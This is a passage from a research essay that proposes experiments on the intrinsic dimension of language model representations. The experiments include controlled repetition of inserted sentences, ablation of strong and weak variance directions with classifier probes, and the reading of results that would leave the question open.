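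Each version needs several random seeds, because geometric results can fluctuate during training. When Domenichelli and colleagues predicted ID from linguistic features in Apertus-8B, R² in the early layer varied between 0.25 and 0.42 across checkpoints, with no steady trend.

Repetition of particular texts needs a separate test. Some texts are easier to memorise than others, so comparing naturally common texts with rare ones cannot isolate the effect of repetition. An experimenter could randomly assign template sentences to four groups of 10,000 and insert each sentence into the corpus 0, 1, 10 or 100 times, depending on its group. At about 22 tokens per sentence, the copies would add 24 million tokens, or 0.3% of the total. Any difference in ID between the groups would come from how often the model saw the sentences.

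Domenichelli and colleagues found similar ID distributions for excerpts from the training and test portions of the Pile. This hints that seeing a text during training has little effect on its ID. Most of those excerpts were probably not repeated often, so the groups with 10 and 100 copies would be more informative.

### Removing directions

The experiments so far show which texts have a high dimension, but not whether the model uses the extra directions. Lee and colleagues leave this causal question to later work.

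An experimenter could divide the directions in a middle layer into strong ones, which together account for 90% of the variance, and weak ones, which account for the rest. They would then remove one set and train two simple classifiers on what remains. The first would identify who acted on whom, and the second would identify which of several synonyms appeared in the sentence. If d reflects surface variety, removing the weak directions should reduce the second classifier's accuracy much more than the first's. Removing the same number of random directions would provide a baseline.

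The classifiers should receive only the edited vector, because if the model continued processing the text, its later layers could recover the lost information from other positions. Li and colleagues found that weak directions help a model answer science questions, which suggests that wording and meaning will not separate cleanly.

Removing straight directions tests d more than ID. A closer test of ID would take each text separately, find the main directions in which its neighbours vary, keep about as many of them as the ID, and project the text's vector onto the flat patch they span. If ID counts meaningful features, the projected vector should still encode who acted on whom.

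Experimenters could also try to remove meaning directly. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni average the vectors of sentences that share a property, and use the averages to separate meaning from syntax. They warn that subtracting such an average can create spurious signals, so they remove only each vector's component along it. As a further check, *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms* switches off neurons identified using English sentences and tests the effect on jabberwocky. If removing a supposed grammar direction harmed the model's performance only on sentences with real words, the direction would probably encode something other than grammar.

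### Results that would leave the question open

In the first experiment, ID will most likely fall under a fixed reordering. That result would rule out final words and added variety as the whole explanation, but the cause could still be lost meaning, lost grammar or unfamiliarity.

A flat ID in the second experiment would also be ambiguous, because a single vector may omit meaning that the model can work out. *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) tested this with pairs of sentences that have similar words but do not always mean the same thing. Models that read both sentences together were better at telling whether the meanings matched than classifiers that used a separately computed vector for each sentence. Training the classifiers on 49,000 pairs did not close the gap.

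In the fourth experiment, a low ID in the model trained on a fixed reordering would be uninformative if that model had not learned the order. The comparison would be valid only if the model's perplexity were close to that of the model trained on ordinary text. A recovery in the model trained on random order would be easier to interpret, because sequence meaning could not explain it.

If ID and spectral entropy rose and fell together in every experiment, that would support Schulte and Rügamer's claim that ID estimates reflect the spread of variance, but the spread could still depend on meaning. If k still determined which of two datasets had the higher ID after all the controls, proponents of each reading would have to state the scale at which it applies.
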